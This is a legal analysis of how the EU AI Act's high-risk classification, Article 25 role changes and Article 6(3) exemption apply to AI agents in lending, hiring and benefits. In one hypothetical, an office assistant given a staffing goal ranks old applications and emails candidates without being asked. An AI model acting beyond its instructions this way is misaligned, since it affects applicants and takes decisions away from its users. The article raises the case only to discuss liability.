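# High-risk classification of AI agents under the EU AI Act: finance, healthcare, employment and eligibility decisions

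## What the AI Act regulates and when its high-risk rules apply

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages that run to August 2028. Most of its duties depend on what a system is for, and the heaviest apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many that help decide who gets a loan, a job, medical treatment or a public benefit.

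AI agents can also make decisions of this kind. An AI agent is an AI system that takes in information, chooses steps and carries them out through tools such as databases, payment systems or email. While older software might produce a score for an employee to look at, an agent can gather the documents, assess them and act on the result. If its work puts it in the high-risk category, the firm that makes it and the organisation that uses it take on duties of risk management, record-keeping, disclosure and human oversight.

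The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives one reason for the law. People often cannot find out why an AI system reached a particular decision, so it is hard to tell whether someone lost out unfairly, for instance in a hiring decision or an application for a public benefit. The Commission believes older legislation gives some protection, but not enough.

### Four levels of risk, and two routes into the high-risk one

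The Commission sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems, the next level, are legal only if they meet a long list of requirements. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. All other systems carry minimal or no risk, and the Act leaves them largely unregulated. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which others build their products.

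Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can become high-risk. The first covers a system that is itself a product regulated under the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the relevant law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. Some medical software is high-risk for this reason. The second covers the uses in Annex III, a closed list spanning eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes credit scoring and the sorting of job applications. Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies, and Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems whose task is minor.

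### The parties, in one loan application

Suppose a customer applies on a bank's website for a €12,000 car loan. An AI agent reads the application and asks for a missing payslip. It fetches the customer's record from a credit bureau, estimates what the customer can afford and compares the result with the bank's lending policy. It then pays out the loan or sends a refusal, without any employee having opened the file.

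*Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, defines an *AI system* as a machine-based system that has some degree of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. It infers from its input what outputs to produce, such as forecasts, text, recommendations or decisions, which can affect the physical world or a digital one. The lending agent easily fits this definition because it makes inferences, has some autonomy and produces output that moves money. The language model inside it is a *general-purpose AI model*, meaning that it "displays significant generality", can perform many distinct tasks competently and can be used in many different applications.

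The *provider* is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. If a software company sells the lending agent under its own brand, it is the provider of the system, while the developer of the underlying model is the provider of the model. The *deployer*, here the bank, is whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A bank that built the agent for itself would be both provider and deployer. The *market surveillance authority* is the national authority that checks systems and can order corrections and impose penalties.

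None of these definitions mentions agents, but the Act still covers them, according to *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an entry on the European Commission's AI Act help site. The Act does not define "AI agent", and people use the term for different kinds of artefact. However, an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and some form of interface, which makes it an AI system. Agents are therefore not a separate category, and the existing rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to them.

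The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary, and its help page does not bind courts. Even without that page, it would be hard to argue that an agent falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system, which already refers to autonomy and decisions. The 2026 amendments added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act in a new Annex XIV. It appears under "emerging AI technologies" in a list of codes that describes which outside assessors are competent to check which kinds of system. The entry creates no duties for anyone who makes or uses an agent. More specific advice may follow. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, discussed agents in November 2026 as one possible subject for its work.

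### The timetable after the AI Omnibus

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026 and Parliament voted for it on 16 June, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an update from the law firm Osborne Clarke. The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is usually known as the AI Omnibus. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

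The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the amendment to the Act, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; deadline for member states to designate authorities |
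| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties under Article 50; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; older generative systems must mark their output |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

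The bank with the lending agent already has some obligations. It may not use an agent that manipulates customers in harmful ways or exploits their vulnerabilities, and customers who chat with the agent must be able to know that it is a machine. Clancy (2026) noted in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that the chatbot rule kept its August 2026 date while banks gained time on the rest. The bank must also take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, although under the Omnibus it no longer has to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. Until December 2027, however, the Act does not require anyone to test this agent for risk, log what it does or assign a person to oversee it.

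The official reason for the delay is that the standards and supervisory authorities needed for compliance were not ready. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that turn the Act's general wording into requirements engineers can follow, and a provider that meets the relevant standard is presumed to comply with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. Many member states were also late in setting up their supervisory authorities. The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the 2026 date would have raised compliance costs without justification.

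It is unclear how much the extra time will achieve. By October 2026, one standard had come out, on quality management systems for AI providers, and the others were still in development. Under the amended Article 113, the new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, so providers may have to comply in December 2027 with only some of the standards available.

### Systems already in use

Under Article 111(2), if a high-risk system reaches the market or enters service before the high-risk rules apply to it, its providers and deployers must follow those rules only if its design changes significantly from that date onward. The Omnibus specified that this exemption covers a system's type and model, not just the individual copy. For example, a vendor that lawfully sells a hiring agent to one employer in November 2027 may keep selling the same agent to other employers in 2028 and later without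 a conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the requirements), as long as the design stays the same. The bans in Article 5 still apply to exempt systems.

Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody has altered the system. An agent that a benefits office installs in 2027 must therefore comply by then, while a private bank's lending agent of the same age has no final date.

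Whether an older agent remains exempt depends largely on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 of the original Act treats the phrase as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that was not foreseen in the provider's initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The definition fits these older systems badly because they never had a conformity assessment. Vendors often replace the language model inside an agent with a newer one, which can change the agent's behaviour considerably. No rule settles whether the exemption survives such a replacement, so it would be risky for a provider to assume that it does.

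The exemption also strengthens the main objection to the delay, which is that it harms applicants, employees and benefit claimants. The Commission itself says existing law does not protect them well enough, and the Omnibus prolongs that gap by sixteen months in the Annex III areas. The exemption gives vendors a reason to launch before December 2027, because a system launched in time can stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. Defenders of the delay can answer that duties without standards or supervisors would have done little for anyone in 2026, and that data protection and anti-discrimination law continue to apply in the meantime. These are fair arguments for postponement, but much weaker ones for the open-ended exemption, since standards that arrive in 2027 would help providers of old systems as much as providers of new ones.

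### The Commission's guidelines

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date and released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. The draft has three parts, which cover general principles, regulated products, and the Annex III uses. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reported at the time that consultation would end on 23 June, but *AI Act*, a tracker by the law firm Arendt, lists 23 July as the closing date. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, expects the final version by the end of 2026 (*EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, 2026) and is the only source for that date.

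Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the courts can settle what the Act means. They will still matter for enforcement, since the Commission wrote them partly for market surveillance authorities and the amended Article 99 requires member states to take the Commission's guidelines into account when they lay down and apply penalties. A provider that departs from them should record its reasons. Details may still change before the final text. Osborne Clarke thought the draft interpreted one test on the product route broadly enough to bring in substantially more systems.

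The draft covers only classification. The Commission has yet to publish separate guidelines on what providers and deployers must do once a system is high-risk. Article 96 requires those guidelines to cover Articles 8 to 15 (the requirements for the system itself), Article 25 (responsibilities along the supply chain) and Article 26 (the deployer's duties), but sets no date. Guidelines on how the Act's requirements fit together with product law are due by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring a system after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules begin. Uuk reports that the Commission is also taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers must complete before using a high-risk system.

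### Who enforces the rules, and the fines

National market surveillance authorities supervise most high-risk systems. For a bank's lending agent, that role normally goes to the national financial supervisor.

The main exception is that, under the amended Article 75, the AI Office (part of the Commission) alone supervises the provider when the same company or corporate group developed both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. The AI Office also has sole supervision of AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise regulated products such as medical devices, as well as systems that financial institutions provide in connection with their financial services.

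This can split the supervision of a single agent. If a model developer sells its own hiring agent, the AI Office supervises the developer, while a national authority supervises each employer that uses the agent. A national authority that suspects the developer of a breach can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act. If it acts, it can inspect premises, order a company to give access to a system and explain it, and impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply.

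Breaching the high-risk duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, the middle of the three tiers that *EU AI Act penalties enforcement* sets out. (Banned practices can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7%.) For large companies the higher figure applies, so a bank with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises the lower figure applies, and the Omnibus extended that rule to "small mid-caps", the next size of company up. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk €60,000 at most. Each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, so a benefits office may face a large fine in one country and none in another for the same breach.

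## How an agent is classified, and who is responsible

To classify an agent under Article 6(2), the provider establishes that it is an AI system, identifies its intended purpose, and checks whether that purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. The provider does this before selling the agent or putting it into service, and market surveillance authorities can review the result.

### The three steps of the test

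Most agents, like the lending agent, easily pass the first step. The European Commission notes in its draft guidelines that some automated decision-making software falls outside the definition of an AI system, but an agent built on a language model falls within it.

The second step takes more work. The intended purpose is the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. A customer story on the provider's website therefore counts as evidence, as does the manual. The Commission expects providers to describe an agent's functions and scope unambiguously, along with the settings it is meant for if there are several.

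The provider then compares this purpose with Annex III. The list is closed, so an agent that works in one of the eight areas falls under Annex III only if its purpose matches a listed use. Under employment, for example, the list includes selecting job applicants but not answering employees' questions about holiday rules. The European Commission adds that evaluating people need not be a system's only purpose, so a vendor cannot avoid the category by adding harmless functions. Splitting the work among several agents does not avoid it either, since the Commission would assess them together if they jointly serve a listed purpose.

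Autonomy and computing power are not factors in these steps. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a guide for developers, explains that a powerful model does not make an agent high-risk on its own. A program that filters job applications with a small statistical model has a listed purpose, while an agent that rewrites a company's software overnight without supervision does not. Annex III addresses the harm that particular decisions can do to people, and a simple model can wrongly reject an applicant as easily as an advanced one. The Act deals with the dangers of the most capable models in its separate chapter on general-purpose models.

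### Why a human reviewer does not change the category

If the bank has a loan officer approve each of its lending agent's decisions before any money moves, the agent is still high-risk because it evaluates a person's creditworthiness. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose or the area in which it works. Article 14 also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot take a system out of that category by adding it.

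A human reviewer can affect an agent's classification indirectly. Under the Article 6(3) exemption, a provider may argue that its agent performs a narrow or preparatory task, or only improves work that a person has already finished. The provider can cite how the agent and staff divide the work as evidence, but an approval step alone does not prove the argument.

The classification treats careful and careless lenders alike. A wrong score does less harm when a loan officer reads every file and often overrules the agent than when the process is fully automatic, but the provider has to classify the agent before launch, when nobody knows how carefully its customers will review the output. If an approval button were enough to avoid the high-risk rules, vendors would add one to every agent, and applicants would be protected only when the person pressing it had time to read the file.

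### General-purpose agents

The test works well for an agent with one job, but it is much harder to apply to a general office assistant that can search files, write emails, fill in spreadsheets and operate other software on request. Its maker may never have mentioned hiring or credit, although the assistant could help with both.

Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines covers systems that a provider presents as broadly usable without consistently limiting their use. The European Commission takes the intended purpose of such a system to include high-risk uses, especially where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. This makes the system high-risk from the start. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials, including contracts, terms of service, usage policies, manuals and advertising. A clause that forbids high-risk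 use therefore does not help a provider whose examples or marketing promote it.

Suppose two vendors both forbid recruitment use in their terms of service. One has a launch video in which a personnel manager shortlists candidates with the assistant, so its product is high-risk under paragraph 12. The other repeats the restriction in its manual and sales material, explains which tasks the restriction covers and offers no recruitment templates. If it treats the other listed uses the same way, its product probably stays outside the high-risk category. Paragraph 12 does not require the vendor to block recruitment requests technically, although a block would make the restriction more credible.

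The main argument for this reading is that it prevents evasion. Without it, a vendor could sell an assistant to recruiters and avoid every high-risk duty with one sentence in its terms. The vendors that described their products most vaguely would have the fewest obligations. A rejected applicant is affected in the same way whether the software that ranked the applications was sold as a "hiring agent" or as an "assistant". The vendor also profits from the product's breadth and is usually better placed than its customers to test what the product can do.

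The Act itself offers some support for this. *Article 75*, published online by the European Commission, requires national authorities to work with the AI Office when they suspect that certain general-purpose systems break the Act's requirements. It covers systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. Lawmakers therefore seem to have expected that a general-purpose system could be subject to these requirements before any customer altered it.

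The Act's definition of intended purpose is harder to reconcile with paragraph 12. The definition refers to the use the provider specifies, and the Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose. The draft repeats this distinction in paragraph 10, but paragraph 12 treats foreseeability as a sign of what the provider intends. A court could accept this reading for a vendor that advertises its assistant for "any office task", because ranking applicants is an office task. The same reading would be harder to justify for a vendor that lists a dozen ordinary uses and never mentions hiring.

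The other problem is that paragraph 12 could cover most office assistants on the market, because almost any assistant that can read documents can compare CVs. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026), a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, raises a similar concern about Article 25, which governs changes of role. Schnurr warns that a low threshold there could turn many deployers into providers of high-risk systems. That could conflict with the Act's proportionate approach, since general-purpose systems are designed for a wide variety of tasks. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and Microsoft sells office assistants of this kind. The think tank that published it, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, attributes the views to Schnurr alone.

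The worry about breadth is reasonable, but vendors can easily avoid the high-risk classification by consistently excluding high-risk uses. Most will probably do so, because otherwise they would have to show that one product meets the requirements for hiring, lending, education and every other listed use that its materials don't rule out. Paragraph 12 would then change what vendors write and how they advertise, but customers could still use the assistants for hiring, and responsibility for that use would move to them.

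### Who becomes the provider

Whoever builds an agent, for sale or for their own use, is its provider from the start. A company can also become a provider by giving someone else's system a new purpose. Schnurr gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool feeds a job description and a batch of CVs into a prepared prompt, and the system returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Although the chat system is technically unchanged, the company has given it a purpose the Act lists as high-risk and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

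The rule behind this example is the third of three in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the online text of the provision on responsibilities along the supply chain. A deployer, distributor, importer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service
- substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk
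- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

When a company rebrands a system, the parties may allocate the provider's duties differently by contract. A bank can therefore offer a vendor's lending agent under the bank's name and leave those duties with the vendor. Article 25 has no such clause for the other two cases.

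Schnurr illustrates substantial modification with a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses the system to assess employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the vendor did not anticipate these changes in its conformity assessment, the retailer has probably become the provider. The retailer's status is less clear if it only extends the system to all its vacancies, or lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page.

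A change to an agent is not a substantial modification if the vendor's original assessment already covers it. Assessing the agent for all vacancies and a range of cut-offs takes the vendor more work at the start, but customers can then adjust it with less risk of taking on the provider's duties than if the vendor had assessed a single narrow use. The same test applies to the vendor when the agent's behaviour changes after release.

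### What the original vendor and the model maker must supply

When a customer becomes the provider of a system, the original vendor loses that status for the system but must still cooperate. The AI Omnibus spells out this duty. Where relevant, the vendor must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation. Breaches can now bring fines in the Act's middle tier.

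A vendor can avoid the duty to help if it has clearly specified that customers are not to change its system into a high-risk one. A vendor that wants to stay outside the high-risk category under paragraph 12 will already exclude high-risk uses in all its materials, and if suitably worded, that exclusion also removes the duty to help. A customer that ignores the restriction must then document and test a product whose maker has little obligation to help.

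The customer may still have a claim under Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including whoever supplies the model, to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. That help must be enough for the provider to comply fully. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. Unlike the duty to cooperate, this duty has no opt-out. Schnurr notes that it is unclear whether a vendor that has forbidden high-risk changes can still owe help under it. The AI Office may publish voluntary contract templates, which would be especially useful to small agent builders with little bargaining power.

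Model makers also have duties that apply whether or not a model is put to high-risk use. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, they must give companies that plan to build on a model sufficient information about its capabilities and limitations. An agent builder needs this information to judge, for example, whether the model can read scanned payslips reliably, but the builder must still test the finished agent on its actual task.

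Agent builders often train a model further on their own data. This can make them the provider of the modified model as well as of the agent, but the threshold is high. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, the Commission assumes a significant change when the additional training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the builder cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, and a third of 10²³ for others. Training a model on a few thousand past job applications uses far less, so the builder would normally have the duties of a system provider but not those of a model provider. Even above the threshold, CMS notes, the model provider's duties cover only the modification.

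The choice of supplier also affects who supervises the agent. A company that comes under the AI Office because it developed both the model and the agent must report serious incidents to the Office, and the Office's power extends to any deployer in the same corporate group. If a separate company built the agent, a national authority normally supervises that company. If the authority needs information about the model to complete an investigation, the European Commission's text of Article 75 lets it ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The Office must, within 30 days, pass on whatever it considers relevant.

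### An office assistant that ranks job applicants

For example, a logistics company might license a general office assistant for all its staff. The vendor launched the assistant in 2028, so the exemption for older systems does not apply. The head of personnel connects it to the recruitment mailbox and tells it to rank the 180 applicants for a warehouse job, invite the top ten to an interview and reject the rest. Selecting applicants is a listed use, and the assistant does it without anyone checking the ranking.

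If the vendor advertised the assistant for every kind of work and set no consistent limits, the vendor is already the provider of a high-risk system under the Commission's reading. It should have carried out risk management, prepared technical documentation, completed a conformity assessment and registered the system before selling it. The employer is only a deployer, because hiring was within the assistant's intended purpose. It must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the assistant and keep the logs under its control. In practice, a vendor that never regarded its product as high-risk will have supplied no instructions for hiring, so the employer cannot properly carry out its lighter duties.

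A court might instead reject paragraph 12 and hold that hiring is part of the intended purpose only if the vendor specified it. On that view, the assistant was not high-risk when the vendor sold it, and the employer made it high-risk by changing its purpose. The employer would then become the provider and remain the deployer. The vendor would have to cooperate with the employer because it never ruled out changing the assistant into a high-risk system.

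The employer is worst off if the vendor clearly excluded hiring and all other high-risk uses throughout its materials. The employer is again both provider and deployer, but the vendor has no duty to cooperate under Article 25(2).

| The vendor's materials | Who has the provider's duties | Who has the deployer's duties | Help the vendor owes the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims, no consistent limits; paragraph 12 applies | Vendor | Employer | Instructions for use and other information a provider owes its deployers |
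| Broad claims, no consistent limits; a court rejects paragraph 12 | Employer | Employer | Documentation, known failure modes, access for testing |
| High-risk uses clearly excluded throughout | Employer | Employer | None under Article 25(2); unclear under Article 25(4) |

An employer with provider duties would need to produce technical documentation for software it did not write and complete a conformity assessment before the software first ranked applicants. Few logistics companies could do this. It would usually be cheaper to buy a hiring agent whose vendor has already done both, and to block the general assistant's access to applicants' files.

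All three outcomes rest on the assumption that the head of personnel's instruction is enough to give the assistant a hiring purpose. That seems right when management has set up a standing arrangement that determines who gets an interview. AAIF likewise regards connecting a document summariser to hiring records and asking it to rank applicants as a new use case. Schnurr describes personnel staff who rank candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise CVs, with some also asking it for systematic comparisons of skills and experience. It is uncertain whether this is closely enough connected to a high-risk purpose to make the employer a provider.

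If it is not, and the vendor has excluded hiring, nobody has any high-risk duties, even if the summaries influence who gets an interview. If it is, a single prompt from a recruiter could make the employer a provider, perhaps without the employer's knowledge. Schnurr asks the Commission to clarify how the rules apply when everyday use by staff gradually becomes high-risk. Until it does, an employer would be wise to set out in writing what recruiters may ask the assistant to do, and to check whether they comply.

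### Whether the categories fit agents

It is fairly clear that the Act covers agents, but harder to decide how to allocate responsibility for them. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, divides the supply chain into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. This division works well when a person at some stage decides what the system is for.

With an agent, there may be no such decision. Suppose a warehouse manager tells the office assistant to bring the night shift back up to twelve people by March. The assistant finds old applications in a shared folder, ranks them and writes to the best candidates, although the manager didn't ask for a ranking and the vendor didn't offer a hiring tool. Schnurr argues that Article 25 is poorly suited to cases like this, where the purpose emerges from the agent's behaviour rather than from anyone's choice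 to deploy it that way. General-purpose systems also lack an initial conformity assessment that fixes an intended purpose, so there is no baseline for measuring the change.

Paragraph 12 provides a partial answer. If the vendor sold the agent for broad use without consistent limits, high-risk uses were part of its intended purpose from the start, and the vendor is responsible even when the agent chose the task. The case for this rule is stronger for agents than for ordinary chat assistants. A person who asks a chatbot to rank CVs knows what they have asked for, while the warehouse manager may learn about the ranking only after the emails have gone out. The vendor can limit which folders and tools the agent uses and make it stop before it assesses a person.

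That answer fails if the vendor excluded hiring in all its materials and the agent ranked the applicants anyway. An authority could argue that the restriction was never coherent because the vendor sold an agent that did not follow it, or that the employer changed the agent's purpose by giving it a staffing goal and access to old applications. Neither argument fits the Act's wording well. Lawmakers could write separate duties for agents, but they would first have to agree on a definition of "agent", which the Act does not contain. The Commission's planned guidelines on Article 25 are a quicker way to settle which company is responsible, although they could not bind a court.

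## The exemption for minor tasks, and systems made of several agents

An agent with a purpose listed in Annex III is normally high-risk, but Article 6(3) exempts it if its part in the decision is minor. The provider judges whether the exemption applies. If it does, neither the provider nor the deployer has to meet the high-risk requirements, so an employer using an exempt agent has no duty under those rules to oversee it or keep its logs. The exemption is hard to apply to agents because they often combine several tasks and pass their results to one another.

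### Material influence on a decision

The European Commission's *Article 6*, the online text of the classification rules, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This applies if the provider intends the system for at least one of the following:

- a narrow procedural task
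- improving the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment that Annex III covers

Under recital 53, a system materially influences a decision if it affects the substance of the decision and thereby the outcome, whether a person or a machine decides. An agent that estimates an applicant's chance of default materially influences a lending decision, but one that finds the bank's lending policy for a loan officer does not.

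Scores, rankings and recommendations about a particular case don't qualify for the exemption for the same reason, even if a person makes the final decision. They contain an assessment of the applicant, which the person can adopt without making their own. A recruiter who receives 200 applications in ranked order may never open the last hundred. In hiring, the European Commission considers it enough that the output appreciably influences the decision, for example by ranking some applicants above others.

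The Commission treats the four grounds as a complete list, with no separate test of how risky a system is, so a vendor cannot qualify for the exemption by showing that its ranking agent makes fewer mistakes than recruiters do. The Commission also wants the grounds read in light of Article 6(3)'s wording on material influence, and read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A provider could object that the exemption applies where "any" of the conditions is met, so a narrow procedural task should be enough by itself. The two readings will rarely lead to different results, since a task that shapes the outcome is hard to call narrow or preparatory. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

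### What passes and fails under each ground

A *narrow procedural task* changes the form or arrangement of information without judging it. Recital 53 lists turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates as examples. The European Commission adds the example of a system that identifies incomplete forms so that the applicant can correct them. In a visa office, an agent may convert scanned documents to text, file them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. Its task would no longer be narrow and procedural if it ranked or hid documents, labelled some of them "less useful" or commented on an applicant's credibility.

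A small change to a product can make it high-risk. An AI system that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter chose performs a narrow procedural task. If the system works out the necessary qualifications itself, the Commission would classify it as high-risk. Those qualifications can strongly influence who gets the job, and a system that derives them from past hiring may repeat old discrimination.

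*Improving completed human work* requires that a person has already finished an activity and reached a result. The system may then refine or check that result, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished decision or linking each conclusion to its evidence. It must not reach a materially different result, or change the rights or the legal or economic position of anyone affected. If a benefits officer refuses a claim and asks an agent to make the letter clearer, the task qualifies. If the agent replies that the claim should have succeeded, it has reviewed the decision rather than improved it. The Commission points out that lawmakers deliberately chose "improve" instead of "review".

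These conditions are not entirely consistent. If the agent flags an error, the officer may reverse the refusal, which changes the claimant's position. The sensible reading is that the agent may point out the error, while the officer works out what follows from it.

*Detecting decision patterns* allows a system a more substantial role. A school could use one to check whether a teacher's marks show inconsistencies, which is the example in recital 53. The European Commission sets three limits:

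- People must have completed the assessment before the system looks at it.
- The system may compare the result with earlier decisions, but it may not derive criteria from them and propose a new outcome.
- Nobody may change the result without a full human review that also considers the evidence behind the original assessment.

The system must therefore flag a discrepancy and give information about it. An agent that analyses finished eligibility checks to produce quality reports can qualify for the exemption, but an agent that warns an officer during a live case that similar claims usually fail cannot, because the officer has not finished the assessment.

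*Preparatory tasks* come before the assessment, whereas a narrow procedural task can also take place during it. Recital 53 lists indexing, searching, processing and linking, and requires the possible effect on the later assessment to be very low. The Commission considers how close the task is to the final human decision and whether the output is general information or an evaluation of the case. Under this exemption, an agent may give a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines, but may not apply them to the claimant and recommend a refusal.

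Whether a search counts as a minor task can depend on what the agent searches. An agent that finds a certificate in an applicant's file does not change which applicants the recruiter sees. A recruitment agency's tool that searches professional sites and produces a shortlist does determine whom the recruiter sees, and the Commission classifies it as high-risk even though the recruiter sets the criteria.

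### Profiling

A system that meets one of the four grounds for exemption is still high-risk if it profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour.

That definition requires automated processing, personal data and evaluation. Every AI system processes data automatically, and an agent that handles applications will nearly always use personal data, so the dispute is usually about evaluation. According to the European Commission, evaluation always includes some form of prediction, assessment or judgement. Sorting people by age, sex or height does not necessarily qualify. A customs system that uses container numbers, routes and payment methods to find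 suspicious consignments does not profile anyone, because it evaluates goods.

Most agents that assess people profile them. Predicting whether someone will repay a loan means evaluating their economic situation or reliability, and judging whether an applicant suits a job means evaluating their likely performance. Because it profiles applicants, a credit agent would remain high-risk even if its provider could show that its work is only preparatory because a loan officer makes the decision.

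The rule also applies when the system profiles someone other than the applicant. The Commission gives the example of an AI system that looks for deviations from an employer's past hiring decisions and evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. Detecting deviations could qualify for the exemption, but evaluating the recruiters disqualifies the system.

An agent built on a language model can profile people without its provider having planned it. An agent that only copies five jobs and their dates from a CV does not evaluate the applicant, but if it adds that the applicant changes jobs often and may lack commitment, it has judged the person's reliability. A provider that wants the exemption should restrict what the agent can write, for instance to fixed fields, and test whether it stays within those limits.

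### When linked agents count as one system

The rule against splitting a listed task among several agents also limits the exemption. Under paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, a component that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption if the combined purpose or joint outputs of the linked systems materially influence a decision about an individual.

Paragraph 76 makes an exception for procedural or preparatory functions that are "genuinely separable" from the high-risk system and do not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case. It does not define "genuinely separable". A separate vendor, contract or program might suggest that a component is separable, but none of these is enough for the exception, because the component must also meet the condition about outputs.

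A CV extraction tool that hundreds of employers buy as a stand-alone product is plainly separable, both technically and commercially. Once an employer connects it to a ranking agent, however, the agent may receive only what the tool has extracted. If the tool overlooks a qualification, the applicant drops down the list. A practical test is whether a mistake by the component could change anyone's result. Few components that supply information for an assessment would qualify for the exemption under this test, but those that act afterwards, such as a program that archives the files, often would.

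It is less clear whether the extraction tool itself becomes high-risk, or only the combination. Paragraph 75 treats the combined configuration as a single system, while paragraph 90 classifies the component as high-risk because it is part of a larger system. The first approach fits the Act better, since a vendor must classify its product before sale and cannot foresee every connection customers will make. A vendor that advertises its tool as a source of data for ranking agents has a much weaker case that the tool is not high-risk, because that use is part of the tool's intended purpose.

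### Does paragraph 90 exclude every agentic system?

Under paragraph 90, a component loses the exemption if it belongs to a complex system whose joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, or if it is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, the word "or" means that no component of an agentic system can be exempt, even if the system as a whole influences no decision.

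The literal reading of paragraph 90, that agents cannot use the exemption, is probably wrong. The paragraph cites paragraph 72, which concerns natural persons and does not mention agents. The European Commission seems to have meant paragraph 75, under which linked agents count as one system only as long as their actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The Act withholds the exemption from systems that profile people, but not from agents. Under Article 6(7), the Commission can delete one of the four grounds for exemption only by formally amending the Act through a delegated act, and only if concrete and reliable evidence shows that this is necessary. It could hardly remove all four for agents through non-binding guidelines.

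Lawyers have described the rule in different ways. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a combined system loses the exemption when it materially influences an individual decision. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, says agentic systems are assessed together where their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, advises more broadly that multi-agent systems must be assessed end to end. That advice is compatible with the exemption, because the assessment may find that the whole system's work is purely clerical.

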